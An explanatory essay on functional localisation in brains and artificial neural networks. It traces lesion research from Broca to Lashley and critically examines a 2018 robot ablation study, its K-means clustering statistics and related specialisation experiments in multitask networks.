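# Functional localisation in artificial neural networks and in the brain: what it shows when removing a group of neurons always shifts the output the same way

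## What localisation means in a brain and what ablation does to a network

Functional localisation is the idea that particular brain functions, such as speaking or moving a hand, depend on particular parts of the brain. Neurologists have tested this idea for two centuries, mostly by observing what a person or an animal can no longer do after losing some brain tissue. Researchers can run the same test on artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, by switching off any part of a network and running it again. In 2018 Lillian, Meyes and Meisen did this to networks that steered a robot. Each group of neurons they removed shifted the robot's action in a consistent direction, regardless of the camera image, and they concluded that the networks localise function as the human brain does. To judge that conclusion, we need to know what localisation has meant for brains and how switching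 off part of a network changes its calculations.

### The argument over the brain

Franz Gall, a physician, proposed in the late eighteenth century that personality traits and abilities such as language each have their own region of the cerebrum, the large folded mass that makes up most of the human brain. He also believed, wrongly, that the bumps on a skull revealed these traits and abilities. Pierre Flourens, a younger French physiologist, removed parts of animals' brains. The animals lost coordination and balance when he removed the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and lost movement and judgement when he removed the cerebrum. Small lesions caused no specific cognitive loss. This may be because his instruments were too crude to make precise lesions, which is the explanation given in *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* Flourens concluded that cognitive functions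 are spread across the whole cerebrum.

According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, Flourens did not set out to test Gall's ideas and seems to have admired his anatomical work, although histories often describe these experiments as an attempt to refute him. Flourens also did not think the nervous system was uniform. In an 1824 passage that appears in *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, he grants its parts their "proper functions" before declaring unity the reigning principle. So he and Gall disagreed partly about how finely function divides.

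In April 1861 a dying man named Leborgne came under the care of Paul Broca, a surgeon at the Bicêtre hospital near Paris. For twenty-one years Leborgne had answered every question with the syllable "tan", usually said twice, adding a single oath when people failed to understand him. He understood nearly everything. When Broca asked how long he had lived at Bicêtre, he correctly answered twenty-one years by opening his hand four times and then holding up one finger. He died within the week. Broca found a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left side of his brain, mostly in the frontal lobe. The damage was worst in the third frontal convolution, one of the long folds along that lobe.

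From the symptom alone, Broca inferred that articulate speech is a separate faculty, since a patient can lose it while keeping the most closely related faculties. He was less certain where the faculty was located, which only anatomy could settle. He thought a location in the frontal lobes extremely probable but would not yet commit to a single convolution, and he described the evidence that would decide the question. If the lesions that abolish speech were always in the same convolution, the faculty was located there. If they could be anywhere in the brain, it had no specific location. If they were always in the same lobe but not always in the same convolution, functions were localised by region but not by convolution.

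The caution was wise because Leborgne's damage had spread for years and had paralysed his right side, so Broca had to infer where it began from the state of the remaining tissue. According to *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, Pierre Marie called the account of the lesion speculative and the examination of the patient inadequate early in the twentieth century. Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud had also placed language in the same area decades before Broca, based on hundreds of cases.

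Electrical stimulation provided another kind of evidence. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied current to the cortex, the outer layer of the cerebrum, in dogs and found that stimulating different spots moved different parts of the body. They concluded that "certainly individual mental functions, probably all", depend on circumscribed centres in the cortex (translated in Krug, Salzman and Waddell, 2015, *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity*). Evoking movements does not establish this broader claim about mental functions.

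Removing cortex gave less consistent results than stimulating it. *A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) recounts a confrontation at a London congress in 1881. Friedrich Goltz showed a dog that walked and avoided obstacles despite large cortical lesions. David Ferrier showed a monkey with one side of its body paralysed after a lesion confined to the motor cortex, the area where electrical stimulation evokes movement. Ferrier won the argument, partly because an autopsy showed that the dog's lesions were smaller than expected. But the two men had found a real difference between species. Damage to motor cortex usually leaves people with lasting weakness or paralysis. In monkeys the most lasting loss is of fine finger movement, and rats keep most of what they could do before.

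The map of the body on the motor cortex became the standard picture of localisation. Wilder Penfield and Edwin Boldrey published the human version in 1937, after Penfield had stimulated the brains of 126 patients who were awake and could report what they felt. Catani (2017), in *A little man of some importance*, traces the "homunculus", the little man stretched out along the cortex, to their paper. The picture has lasted, with amendments. According to *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, the areas for different body parts overlap substantially, and stimulating some points produces a purposeful movement of several parts together. Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023), in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, also describe a network whose regions sit between those for the body parts.

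Removal experiments on memory gave almost the opposite result. Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, trained rats to run mazes and removed different amounts of cortex from different places. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* summarises his 1929 results, which cover three levels of maze difficulty and six degrees of removal. The rats' performance depended heavily on how much cortex he removed, especially in the hard mazes, and little on where he removed it. Lashley formulated two principles from this. *Equipotentiality* is the capacity of any intact part of the brain to carry out the memory functions of a destroyed part. *Mass action*, which limits equipotentiality, is the principle that performance of a complex function falls in proportion to the amount of tissue lost.

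Lashley did not claim that every function works this way. Lashley and Wiley reported in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* that in some cases an ability depends all-or-nothing on one area. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), by 1950 he held that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, a narrower claim than distribution over the whole cortex. His successors also objected to the maze itself, because a rat learning a maze uses touch, smell, hearing and sight, and so may form many small local associations in many places. A small lesion would then remove a few of them and a large lesion many. The objection is a good one because it explains how mass action could arise from parts that are each entirely local.

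Neurologists describe selective losses like Leborgne's as dissociations. In a *single dissociation*, damage to part A impairs task 1 and spares task 2, as when Leborgne lost speech but kept understanding. A *double dissociation* adds the reverse case, in which damage to part B impairs task 2 and spares task 1. In the usual example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* also uses, patients with damage in Broca's area struggle to produce speech, while patients with damage in Wernicke's area, further back, struggle to understand it.

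*Methods matter* notes that researchers trust double dissociations more than single ones. Suppose one of Lashley's injured rats fails a hard maze but still runs an easy one. This single dissociation gives no reason to believe that separate parts of the brain handle hard and easy mazes, since the hard maze may just need more cortex. A second rat that ran the hard maze but failed the easy one would complete a double dissociation and rule out that explanation. Researchers dispute whether even a double dissociation proves that separate parts exist.

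### What a network computes, and what ablation changes

An artificial neural network is a large calculation that consists of many small ones. Each small one is a *unit*, or artificial neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, and adds up the results along with a constant. It then applies a simple rule to the sum. Under the most common rule, *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), a positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative sum becomes zero:

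h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and h is the unit's *activation*. Suppose a unit has weights 3 and −4 and a constant of zero. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the activation is 2. If the second input rises to 3, the sum is 6 − 12 = −6, and the activation is 0. A ReLU unit is therefore either inactive, with an activation of 0, or active to some positive degree.

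Units come in *layers*, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. In a *fully connected* layer, every unit receives every number from the previous layer and has a separate weight for each. In a *convolutional* layer, common in networks that process images, each unit receives only a small patch of the image or of the previous layer, and a sheet of units applies the same weights to different patches. One sheet might detect vertical edges, with each unit's place in the sheet corresponding to a place in the picture. The layers between input and output are called *hidden* layers.

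The *readout* is the last step, which turns a weighted sum of the final hidden units into the output:

y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ + c

In a network that steers a vehicle, y might be how sharply to turn, with positive numbers for left and negative for right. (Some networks apply one more function to this sum, for example to keep the output within limits.)

A network's weights start as random numbers. The training program runs the network on examples, or lets it act and collect rewards, and then changes every weight slightly in whichever direction improves the result. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times. Nobody assigns jobs to the units, so if some end up detecting edges and others controlling left turns, that is a result of training. A second network with a different random start may do the same task equally well with those jobs in other units, or with no clear jobs for any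 unit.

*Ablation* means disabling chosen units of a trained network, without retraining it, to see how its output changes. The *shift* is the output after ablation minus the output before it, including its sign. The experimenter has to choose what value a disabled unit passes on. The two common choices are *zero ablation*, which sets the unit's activation to zero, and *mean ablation*, which sets it to the unit's average activation over a set of inputs.

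The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation affects what an experiment tests. Imagine a unit whose activations on four camera images are 0, 1, 2 and 5, with an average of 2. On the last image, zero ablation lowers the activation from 5 to 0, while mean ablation lowers it only to 2. On the first image, zero ablation changes nothing, while mean ablation raises the activation from 0 to 2. Zero ablation removes everything the unit contributes, including any part that is the same for every image, whereas mean ablation leaves a constant amount in place and removes only the variation from image to image. Neither method is correct in general, and a result from one can't be used as a result from the other.

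Ablation resembles a brain lesion, but the experimenter knows exactly which units are missing, can restore them, and can run the intact and damaged networks on the same image. Broca had one patient, whose damage had spread over many years, and no record of that brain before the damage. Unlike an animal, a network with frozen weights also cannot recover. According to W. W. Norton, Shepherd Franz, who later taught Lashley the surgery, found in 1902 that cats that had lost a learned escape trick after frontal lesions sometimes relearned it quickly. Such relearning was part of the evidence for equipotentiality, and ablation without retraining cannot produce evidence of this kind.

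### Specialisation and localisation

A group of units in a brain or a network shows *specialisation* if it contributes much more to one function than to others, even if the units are scattered. *Localisation* is specialisation in which the units that share a function also lie close together. Neurologists could often ignore the difference, because wounds and surgery damage neighbouring cells together.

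In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) distinguished specialisation from localisation. He wrote that if memory loss depends on the extent of an injury and hardly at all on its location, the cells that serve a habit may be scattered widely and evenly through the cortex, or there may be no such special cells. Scattered special cells would be specialisation without localisation, while their absence would mean that the cortex has neither, at least for that habit. His lesions could not show which was true, because each removed all the cells in a patch of cortex, whether specialised or not.

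Electrical stimulation has the same limit. Krug and colleagues find it surprising that such a crude method works, and suggest that it may work because neurons with similar responses lie close together and so respond to the current as a group. Genetic methods now let researchers switch particular neurons on or off even when they are mixed in with others, so researchers can test for specialisation without assuming localisation.

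Ablation in a network, like the genetic methods, can select units regardless of the distance between them, because the experimenter simply gives the program a list. A successful ablation experiment can therefore be good evidence of specialisation without being evidence of localisation. The units in a convolutional layer at least have a layout, which follows the image. In a fully connected layer, a unit's position is only its number in a list, and it is doubtful whether "together in space" means anything.

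The brain is also a complicated standard of comparison. Lesion studies now often include hundreds of patients, and the deficits they record frequently don't match any single region. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* reports that amnesia, for example, can follow damage outside the hippocampus, the structure neurologists most associate with memory. Researchers have therefore mapped some deficits to networks of connected regions. Anyone trying to show that an artificial network localises function "as the brain does" would have to specify the function and the brain being compared.

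There are three main views of why removing a group of units might always shift the output the same way. The first is that training has produced specialised parts, each with its own contribution to the behaviour. The second is that function is spread across interacting units, so disturbing one element at a time is a poor guide to what any of them does. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* identifies this method as the main framework of lesion research. The third is that the direction is fixed because the readout uses the same weights for every image, whether or not the removed units had a function of their own.

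## The robot study in which every removed group shifted the action one way

A research group at RWTH Aachen University had trained neural networks to play the wire-loop game, in which a robot arm guides a metal loop along a bent wire without letting the two touch. The networks learned the task but moved inaccurately. They rarely learned to go straight ahead even along a straight stretch of wire, although training penalised every motion that made no progress. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) studied how such a network arranges what it has learned. They used ablation to look for two properties of brains, resistance to damage and localisation of function, and reported finding both.

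### The robot and its network

A camera on the robot's tool photographs the wire just ahead of the loop. The network turns the photograph into one movement, the robot carries it out, and the camera takes the next photograph. Each movement has three parts: a step forward of up to 3 centimetres, a sideways step of up to 3 centimetres, and a turn of up to 90 degrees. The network outputs one number for each part, from 0 to 1 for the forward step and from −1 to 1 for the sideways step and the turn, with positive values for left and negative values for right.

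The network starts with three convolutional layers, which have 30, 15 and 10 sheets of units. After each one, a *pooling* step shrinks the sheets by keeping only the largest value in every two-by-two block. Two fully connected layers follow, with 400 and 200 units, and then the three outputs.

The researchers trained the network with *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), a method of learning by trial and error for tasks in which an action can take any value within a range. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Mobile Robots* (2019) describes using the same method to teach simulated soccer robots to plan their movements. DDPG trains two networks together. The *critic* learns to estimate how much future reward an action will bring. The *actor* chooses the actions, and training adjusts its weights to favour actions with higher estimates from the critic. The researchers removed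 groups of neurons only from the actor.

Training also used *dropout* at a rate of 0.2, which switches off a random fifth of the units at each step. This makes a network less likely to depend on any single unit.

Lillian and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting weights and on different wire paths, and stopped training each one when it could get along a wire. If the same internal arrangement appeared in all five, it would have to come from something they shared, such as the task, the network design or the training method.

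### Ten removals per network

The researchers ablated the second-to-last layer, which is the layer of 200 units if the three outputs count together as the last layer. They divided it into ten groups of neighbouring units, with 20 units per group if the groups were equal. They removed one group at a time and left the other nine in place. To remove a group, they set all the weights and constants of its units to zero, which amounts to zero ablation.

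They then tested each network on 24 images, eight from each of three categories of wire. No robot moved in this part. They ran every image through the intact network and each damaged version, and compared the outputs. They ignored the forward number because it hardly varied between images, which left two numbers per image, or 48 *features* per ablation group. With ten groups in each of five networks, the full data set was a table of 50 rows and 48 columns.

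Lillian and colleagues found that, for each group in every network, removing the group shifted the output in the same direction for every image. Suppose the intact network responds to a left-hand bend with a sideways output of 0.5 and to a right-hand bend with −0.4. Removing one group changes these outputs to 0.3 and −0.6, a shift of 0.2 to the right in both cases. The robot would still step left at the left-hand bend, but less far, and would step further right at the right-hand one. In the study, only a few groups changed the action by a large margin when removed.

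Chance is very unlikely to explain this. If the direction of the shift were a coin toss for each image, all 24 images would agree about once in 8 million tries. The images resemble one another, so the real odds are less extreme, but the agreement held for all 50 groups. However, the paper states the result in only one sentence and illustrates it with one typical network's outputs for a single image. It gives no count of exceptions and no measure of how much the size of a shift varied between images.

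The result also differs from the paper's description of what localisation would look like. According to the paper, removing a region involved in turning the robot left should change the outputs for images of left-turning wires. Those outputs did change, but the outputs for every other kind of wire also shifted in the same direction. A group that pushes the robot left on every image isn't obviously specialised for following left-turning wires. It could add a constant push to the left that other groups offset, and that push might follow from the readout alone.

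### Fifty groups sorted into six effect clusters

The third ablation group in one network doesn't necessarily correspond to the third in another. To find counterparts across networks, the researchers sorted all 50 groups by their effects using *K-means*. This method treats each group as a point with 48 coordinates, so that two groups whose removal changed the outputs similarly lie close together. The experimenter chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres among the points. It then assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

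K-means will divide any data into any number of clusters, so the authors needed a way to choose k. They used the *silhouette score*. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and let b be its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. *Silhouette width using generalized mean* gives Rousseeuw's original definition:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

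A point with a value near 1 is well inside its cluster, a point near 0 is between two clusters, and a point near −1 is in the wrong cluster. The score for a whole clustering is the average over all points. If a point's average distance is 2 to the other points in its own cluster and 2.9 to those in the nearest other cluster, s is 0.9 / 2.9, or about 0.31.

Lillian and colleagues tried every number of clusters from 2 to 12. Six consistently scored best, with an average silhouette of 0.309. The other scores lay close together, and the score for six was 4.9 interquartile ranges (the width of the middle half of a set of values) above the median. They inferred that there are six types of ablation group, with six "loosely-defined roles". Every effect cluster contained groups from at least four of the five networks, and three had groups from all five. Each cluster also had its own typical shift.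 For example, removing a group from either of two clusters moved the output strongly to the right.

The researchers reasoned that a group's role is the opposite of the shift its removal causes, so a group whose loss moves the robot right must normally push it left. They concluded that the network shows "clear localization of function" in the same way as the human brain. No removal completely destroyed the network's ability to perform an action, which they compared to the brain's resistance to damage. In their view, several groups contribute to each movement, and an ablation disables only one pathway.

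They called the work a first step, admitted that the division into ten groups might be arbitrary, and wanted experiments with finer divisions and more data. Their data set was small because they trained on a real robot in real time. They described only a group's *average* function, because neighbouring units may not all do the same thing.

The evidence for resistance to damage is weaker than it looks, partly because the network was trained with dropout, which repeatedly switched off about 40 of its 200 units at random. Removing 20 units afterwards is a milder disturbance than the one it was trained to handle, so its tolerance may come from dropout and need not show anything about how networks organise themselves. The study also measured the ability to perform an action from outputs for still images. It does not report any test in which a damaged network steered the robot, where small errors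 could add up from one step to the next.

### How much the clusters prove

The finding that each effect cluster has a typical direction is partly circular. K-means clustered the groups by how similar their removal effects were, so the members of a cluster were bound to have similar effects. Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, discuss this problem in psychology. They cite Chen and Witten's demonstration that researchers who form clusters with K-means and then test for differences on the same data find significant differences too often, even where no real clusters exist. The finding that each single group shifts the output one way doesn't have this problem, because it came from comparing each network with itself before any clustering.

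The clusters could still be real if the points fell into six well-separated clumps, but a silhouette of 0.309 is low. *Evaluating performance of health care facilities at meeting HIV-indicator reporting requirements* gives Kaufman and Rousseeuw's grades, in which an average above 0.7 indicates a strong division of the data, one above 0.5 a reasonable division, and anything lower a weak division that may be artificial. Data have no substantial structure below a floor that is usually set at 0.2 or, in *Classifying development stages of primeval European beech forests*, 0.25. The robot result is a little above both floors.

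Data with no groups can produce a similar silhouette score. Pinto and colleagues ran K-means on simulated data sets with known structure and on 8,360 students' answers to questionnaires about anxiety and related traits. The table compares their best silhouette scores with the one from the robot study.

| Data | Real groups | Clusters chosen | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | none | 10 | about 0.135 |
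| One bell-shaped cloud, features unrelated | none | 7 | about 0.115 |
| One bell-shaped cloud, features correlated | none | 2 | just above 0.26 |
| Student questionnaires | probably a continuum | 2 | about 0.31 |
| Five well-separated clouds | 5 | 5 | about 0.82 |
| Robot ablation groups | unknown | 6 | 0.309 |

Of the two bell-shaped clouds, the one with correlated features scored more than twice as high. Correlation stretches the cloud into a long shape, which K-means can cut neatly in half. The robot data must be strongly correlated too, because of the study's main result. If removing a group shifts the output the same way on all 24 images, the 24 sideways features largely repeat one another, and so do the 24 turning features. Roughly two numbers then describe each ablation group, its sideways shift and its turning shift. K-means could cut fifty points scattered smoothly over that plane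 into six sectors, such as "strongly right" or "slightly left with a right turn", even if there were no six distinct types of group. The comparison with the table is loose, since the simulations had 2,000 points and the robot study had 50, but it shows that a score near 0.3 doesn't prove there are separate clusters.

The consistency of the six-cluster result does not settle the question either, because K-means also split the correlated cloud into exactly the same two halves on every run.

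The importance of the gap of 4.9 interquartile ranges depends on the size of the interquartile range, which isn't reported. If it was 0.01, for instance, the median score was about 0.26, and six clusters scored only slightly better than the other numbers of clusters tried. The silhouette also needs at least two clusters, so the search could not have found a single cluster. The gap statistic can, because it compares a clustering with clusterings of structureless data. In results included in *The elbow statistic* (2026), it correctly chose a single cluster for 99 of 100 structureless data sets with two features, and for all 100 with twenty.

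A direct check would run the same analysis on artificial data without groups and count how often it scores 0.309 or more. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026), a study of knotted cords that the Inka used as records, reports this check with 1,000 shuffled versions of each data set. For two of the data sets, the real silhouettes were 0.062 and 0.068, while the shuffled versions averaged 0.259 and 0.284. The clustering method was different, so these values don't carry over to the robot study, but they show how high shuffled data can score.

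However, shuffling would be too easy a test for the robot data. Shuffling each column separately would destroy the agreement between images, so the real data could look more clustered than the shuffled data just because the images agree. A fairer comparison would use simulated points with the same averages and correlations as the real ones but no clusters. The khipu analysis also included such a test.

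A low silhouette doesn't show that groups are absent, so some of this criticism can go too far. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2020), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, simulated real but overlapping groups. With four equal groups and 40 observations in total, K-means reached the usual silhouette threshold of 0.5 in only 9% of runs when the groups were moderately separated, but in every run when they were further apart. Even at the moderate separation, it assigned more than 80% of observations to the right group. The highest silhouette that a data set allows can also be well below 1. *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering* (2025) shows how to calculate a ceiling for a given data set, and 0.309 might be close to the ceiling for this one. The ablation groups could therefore still fall into six overlapping types.

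Fifty points are too few to find out. Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 observations for each expected subgroup, or 120 to 180 for six. The robot study had about eight per cluster, and these came from only five independently trained networks.

### Whether the same clusters recur in every network

Each cluster included groups from four or five networks, which Lillian and colleagues took as evidence that every newly trained network develops regions with the same functions. To judge this, we need to know how many networks a cluster would span by chance. The paper's text doesn't give the cluster sizes, but 50 groups in six clusters average just over eight groups per cluster.

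Suppose, then, that we draw 8 of the 50 groups at random. Write C(n, 8) for the number of ways to choose 8 things from n. There are C(50, 8) possible draws, and C(40, 8) of them miss a particular network altogether. Subtracting the draws that miss each network, and correcting for those that miss several, gives the probability that all five networks appear:

[C(50, 8) − 5·C(40, 8) + 10·C(30, 8) − 10·C(20, 8) + 5·C(10, 8)] / C(50, 8) ≈ 0.39

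A similar count gives a probability of about 0.51 for covering exactly four networks. A random cluster of eight therefore covers at least four networks about 90% of the time and all five about 39% of the time. Among six such clusters, we would expect two or three to cover all five networks, and the study found three. The chance that all six cover at least four is about half. The observed spread is about what random sorting would produce.

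This calculation assumes that the clusters are similar in size. A random cluster of five groups would cover four or more networks only 47% of the time, so if some clusters were that small, their spread would be a little more impressive. On the other hand, the paper describes normalising the data from each network before clustering. If this involved subtracting each network's average, the ten points from each network would have the same average, and clusters would mix the networks even more readily than random draws.

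### Unclear points and missing controls

The paper describes the output layers as using ReLU, which can't produce negative numbers, yet moving or turning right requires a negative output. If the description were accurate, the robot could never have gone right. Probably only the hidden layers used ReLU, and some other function kept the outputs between −1 and 1. The output function matters for the main result because a ReLU output already at zero can't shift any lower. A function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1 would preserve the direction of every shift and only shrink those near the limits.

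The description of dropout raises a similar question, because it applies dropout to all the fully connected layers, including the outputs, which would have replaced a fifth of the robot's commands with zero during training. The paper also refers to "both types of models" in its results and to several architectures in its abstract, but reports results for only one. It is also unclear whether the 48 features were the outputs themselves or their differences from the intact network's outputs. Without normalisation, clustering the outputs themselves would partly group the ablations by network.

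None of these gaps undermines the observation that each removal shifted the output one way. The larger problem is that the researchers had nothing to compare it with, because they ablated only one layer, whose units feed directly into the outputs. Units in the 400-unit layer affect the outputs only through the next layer of ReLU units, which are active for some images and inactive for others. Removing a group from the 400-unit layer could easily shift the output left on one image and right on another. If the shifts still went one way, that would be better evidence that the groups have roles of their own.

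Each ablation group also consisted of neighbouring units. The authors acknowledged that related functions might not lie close together in a neural network, but argued that convolutions on images preserve spatial information. However, they removed units from a fully connected layer, where it is unclear whether being neighbours means anything. They could have tested this by removing 20 units drawn at random from across the layer. If scattered groups shifted the output just as consistently, the result would not support localisation, though it might still fit specialisation.

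The most informative comparison would have been with an untrained network that has the same layers but keeps its original random weights, and so has learned nothing about wires. If removing groups from that network also shifted the output one way on every image, training could not be what fixes the direction. Lillian and colleagues do not report running this test, which needs no robot and very little computing.

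## The view that training produces specialised parts

The robot in the wire-loop study had only one task, but the general argument for specialised parts concerns networks and brains that perform several. Suppose a network has to perform two tasks, and the features that help with one are of little use for the other. If every unit serves both tasks, each weight has to be a compromise, whereas separate groups of units can each be suited to one task. Training and natural selection both favour changes that improve performance, so both should produce separate parts where these work better than shared ones. The argument does not imply that every ability has its own part, because sharing units does little harm when two tasks need the same features.

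If training produces specialised parts, removing one should cause a *selective loss*, in which one ability suffers much more than the others. A general drop in performance is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the network was using the removed units. A shift in one direction, as in the robot study, differs from both, because the network might keep all its abilities but become biased in that direction.

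### Faces and objects

The human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces. This separate system might be an accident of evolution, or it might be a better way to recognise things. Nancy Kanwisher's group at MIT tested the second explanation with convolutional networks in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022).

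A network trained to recognise faces did poorly on objects, and one trained to recognise objects did poorly on faces. The two tasks therefore need different features, so a network that does both should benefit from having a separate part for each.

The researchers then trained a single network to recognise both faces and objects. To find out whether it used the same units for both tasks, they ranked its units by how much each task depended on them, removed the units that ranked highest for one task, and tested the network on both. Removing the units that mattered most for faces mainly damaged face recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects mainly damaged object recognition, a pattern called a double dissociation. The ranking alone could not have produced this result. If both tasks had depended equally on the same units, the two rankings would have picked out the same units,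 and removing them would have damaged both tasks.

According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the network used general visual machinery in its early stages and had parts dedicated to faces only in its final stages, as in the brain. Its training did not reward separating the tasks, unlike training that penalises long connections.

Dobs and colleagues also tested food and cars to see whether faces were a special case. They found separation for other categories too, though to varying degrees, which supports a general tendency towards specialisation. However, neuroscientists have not established a brain region for cars comparable to the ones for faces, so the benefits of separation cannot fully explain which regions a brain has. How much a person or a species uses a skill presumably matters as well.

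MIT News quotes Kanwisher as concluding that the brain has a separate face system "because that is what an optimized solution looks like." The paper extends its finding to brains only as a conjecture. This is appropriate because the experiment shows that optimisation can separate faces from objects without any built-in instruction to do so, but evolution and childhood learning could have produced the same arrangement in another way. The experiment is also evidence only of specialisation, not of spatial localisation, because the researchers chose units by their importance to a task rather than their position.

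*A tale of two lexica* extends the argument to spoken words, which the brain processes along two pathways, a dorsal one that links sound to speech movements and a ventral one that links sound to meaning. The paper uses neural networks to argue that each pathway may have its own store of words because the two tasks favour different features. This supports the claim that separation is useful, but the evidence does not come from removing units.

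Training may not fully explain why some units respond to faces. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports such units in networks that still have random weights. A unit's preference for faces is therefore weak evidence that training specialised it. Removing the unit is a better test because it measures how much a trained skill depends on that unit, but chance preferences in the starting weights could still influence which units become specialised for faces during training.

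Networks trained on everyday images, with no category labels and no separate face task, also develop units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Removing each set causes a different recognition deficit. The separation in these networks must therefore come from the images and the general learning method.

### Twenty tasks in one network

A group at New York University had obtained similar evidence three years before the face study, using tasks that depend on memory and decisions. Guangyu Robert Yang, then a graduate student in Xiao-Jing Wang's laboratory there, explains in the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019) that the group wanted to know why the brain has multiple areas. Their intuition was that an animal must specialise to do many tasks.

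Yang, Wang and colleagues trained *recurrent* networks, in which units feed back into one another, which lets the network retain information after its input ends. Their standard network had 256 recurrent units and learned 20 tasks, most of them known from animal experiments. In one task the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus, and in the "anti" version, in the opposite direction. In others it had to compare two stimuli, sometimes after holding the first in memory. A separate input indicated which task to perform.

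After training, the researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied from one stimulus to another within each task. This variation indicates how much information the unit carries about that task's stimuli. They used K-means to group the units by their pattern of variation across all the tasks, and found about 15 clusters. Then they removed one cluster at a time and tested the network on every task.

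One cluster was specialised for the anti tasks. Two others were specialised for decisions, one for each of the network's two types of stimulus. Another was active both when the network compared stimuli directly and when it compared them from memory. The clusters therefore matched processes shared by several tasks, and no task had its own cluster. The same pattern appeared in networks trained independently with the same settings.

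These losses are selective, and the method avoids the circularity of the robot study's clusters. Yang's group clustered units by their activity in the intact network, not by the effects of removing them, so removing a cluster could have failed to cause a selective loss, for example by damaging all the tasks equally.

The group trained 256 networks with different settings, and those that learned all 20 tasks had between 2 and 30 clusters, the lowest and highest numbers the clustering method allowed. The number of clusters depended most on the function that converts a unit's summed input into its activation. More than 80% of networks with ReLU, or a smoothed version of it, had more than five clusters, while about 80% of networks whose activations level off at a maximum had only two. The researchers could not explain the difference. So training on many tasks doesn't always produce specialised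 units, even when the network learns every task.

Later work focused on the computations that units carry out rather than on the units themselves. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained similar networks on 15 tasks and found recurring patterns of activity, called *dynamical motifs*, that each perform one computation. For instance, a network can remember a direction by settling into one of many stable states arranged in a ring, each representing a different direction. Every task that required remembering a direction used the same ring. In networks whose activations could not be negative, particular clusters of units implemented the motifs, and removing a cluster impaired performance on the tasks that used its motif.

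Driscoll and colleagues found shared motifs in every type of network they tried, including types in which the motifs did not belong to clusters of units. A network can therefore have distinct, reusable computations without distinct groups of units to perform them, and removing units may not reveal how the computations are divided. Networks almost ten times as large also shared motifs, although the researchers had expected that small networks might share them only to save space.

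Removing a cluster can also affect one task unevenly. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* describes networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. The researchers removed each cluster in turn, and also ran the networks with only one cluster active. A cluster could matter much more to a task with one type of input than to the same task with the other type, a difference that a label such as "the decision cluster" would hide.

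Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used very simple networks that they could control precisely to study when modules specialise. The modules specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when the network had very limited resources. Building a network out of separate modules was not generally enough to make them specialise. Specialisation also changed over time as information flowed through the network, so a single measurement could be misleading.

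These conditions give little reason to expect specialised parts in the robot network. It learned only one task, and left-hand and right-hand bends probably require much the same features, since the network has to find the wire and judge its angle in both cases. Its 200-unit layer fed only three outputs, so there is little reason to think it was short of units. Dropout also favoured spreading each function over many units. However, its hidden units apparently used ReLU, and the 20-task networks that used ReLU usually formed clusters. The success of the face and 20-task experiments lends the robot result only modest support, because those networks had several distinct tasks to separate.

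### A virtual rat and a maze

Networks that control a moving body are closer to the robot study. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues built a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom and trained one network to move it (*Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, 2019). The rat learned four tasks: jumping over gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping an orb twice with a forepaw about 800 milliseconds apart. The network had to identify the current task from visual input.

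The network has a *core*, which learned to predict future reward, and one or more *policy* layers, which produce the movements. In the tapping task, the researchers ranked units by how strongly their activity changed while the rat reared up or made a spinning jump towards the orb. They disabled the top-ranked units by fixing each at its average activation between the first and second taps, a form of mean ablation. Disabling 64 units in the final policy layer disrupted the spinning jump. After they disabled units in the core, the rat could still make the jump but sometimes missed the orb.

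The rat got worse at one movement, but it isn't clear how selective the loss was. The researchers disabled 64 of the 128 units in the final layer, and losing half the units next to the output might spoil a difficult jump regardless of which units they were. The loss would be selective only if the rat kept its other movements, such as running, after the same ablation, and if disabling 64 randomly chosen units had a smaller effect.

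The contrast between the layers is more informative, because damage to the core affected the aim of the jump, while damage to the policy layer affected the jump itself. However, the researchers had built part of this division into the network by training the core only to predict reward and preventing the training of the movements from changing it. We would expect that design to produce specialised layers, so they are weak evidence that training creates specialised parts on its own.

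Merel and colleagues also tried the reverse of ablation. They recorded the average activity of units during a movement and imposed it on the network at another time. Imposing the activity recorded during a spin on the policy layers sometimes made the rat spin, depending on its posture and what it was already doing. Activating the core rarely caused spins but occasionally caused dashes, similar to the way the rat searched for orbs. The same intervention could have different effects in different situations, unlike the removals in the robot study, which always had an effect in the same direction.

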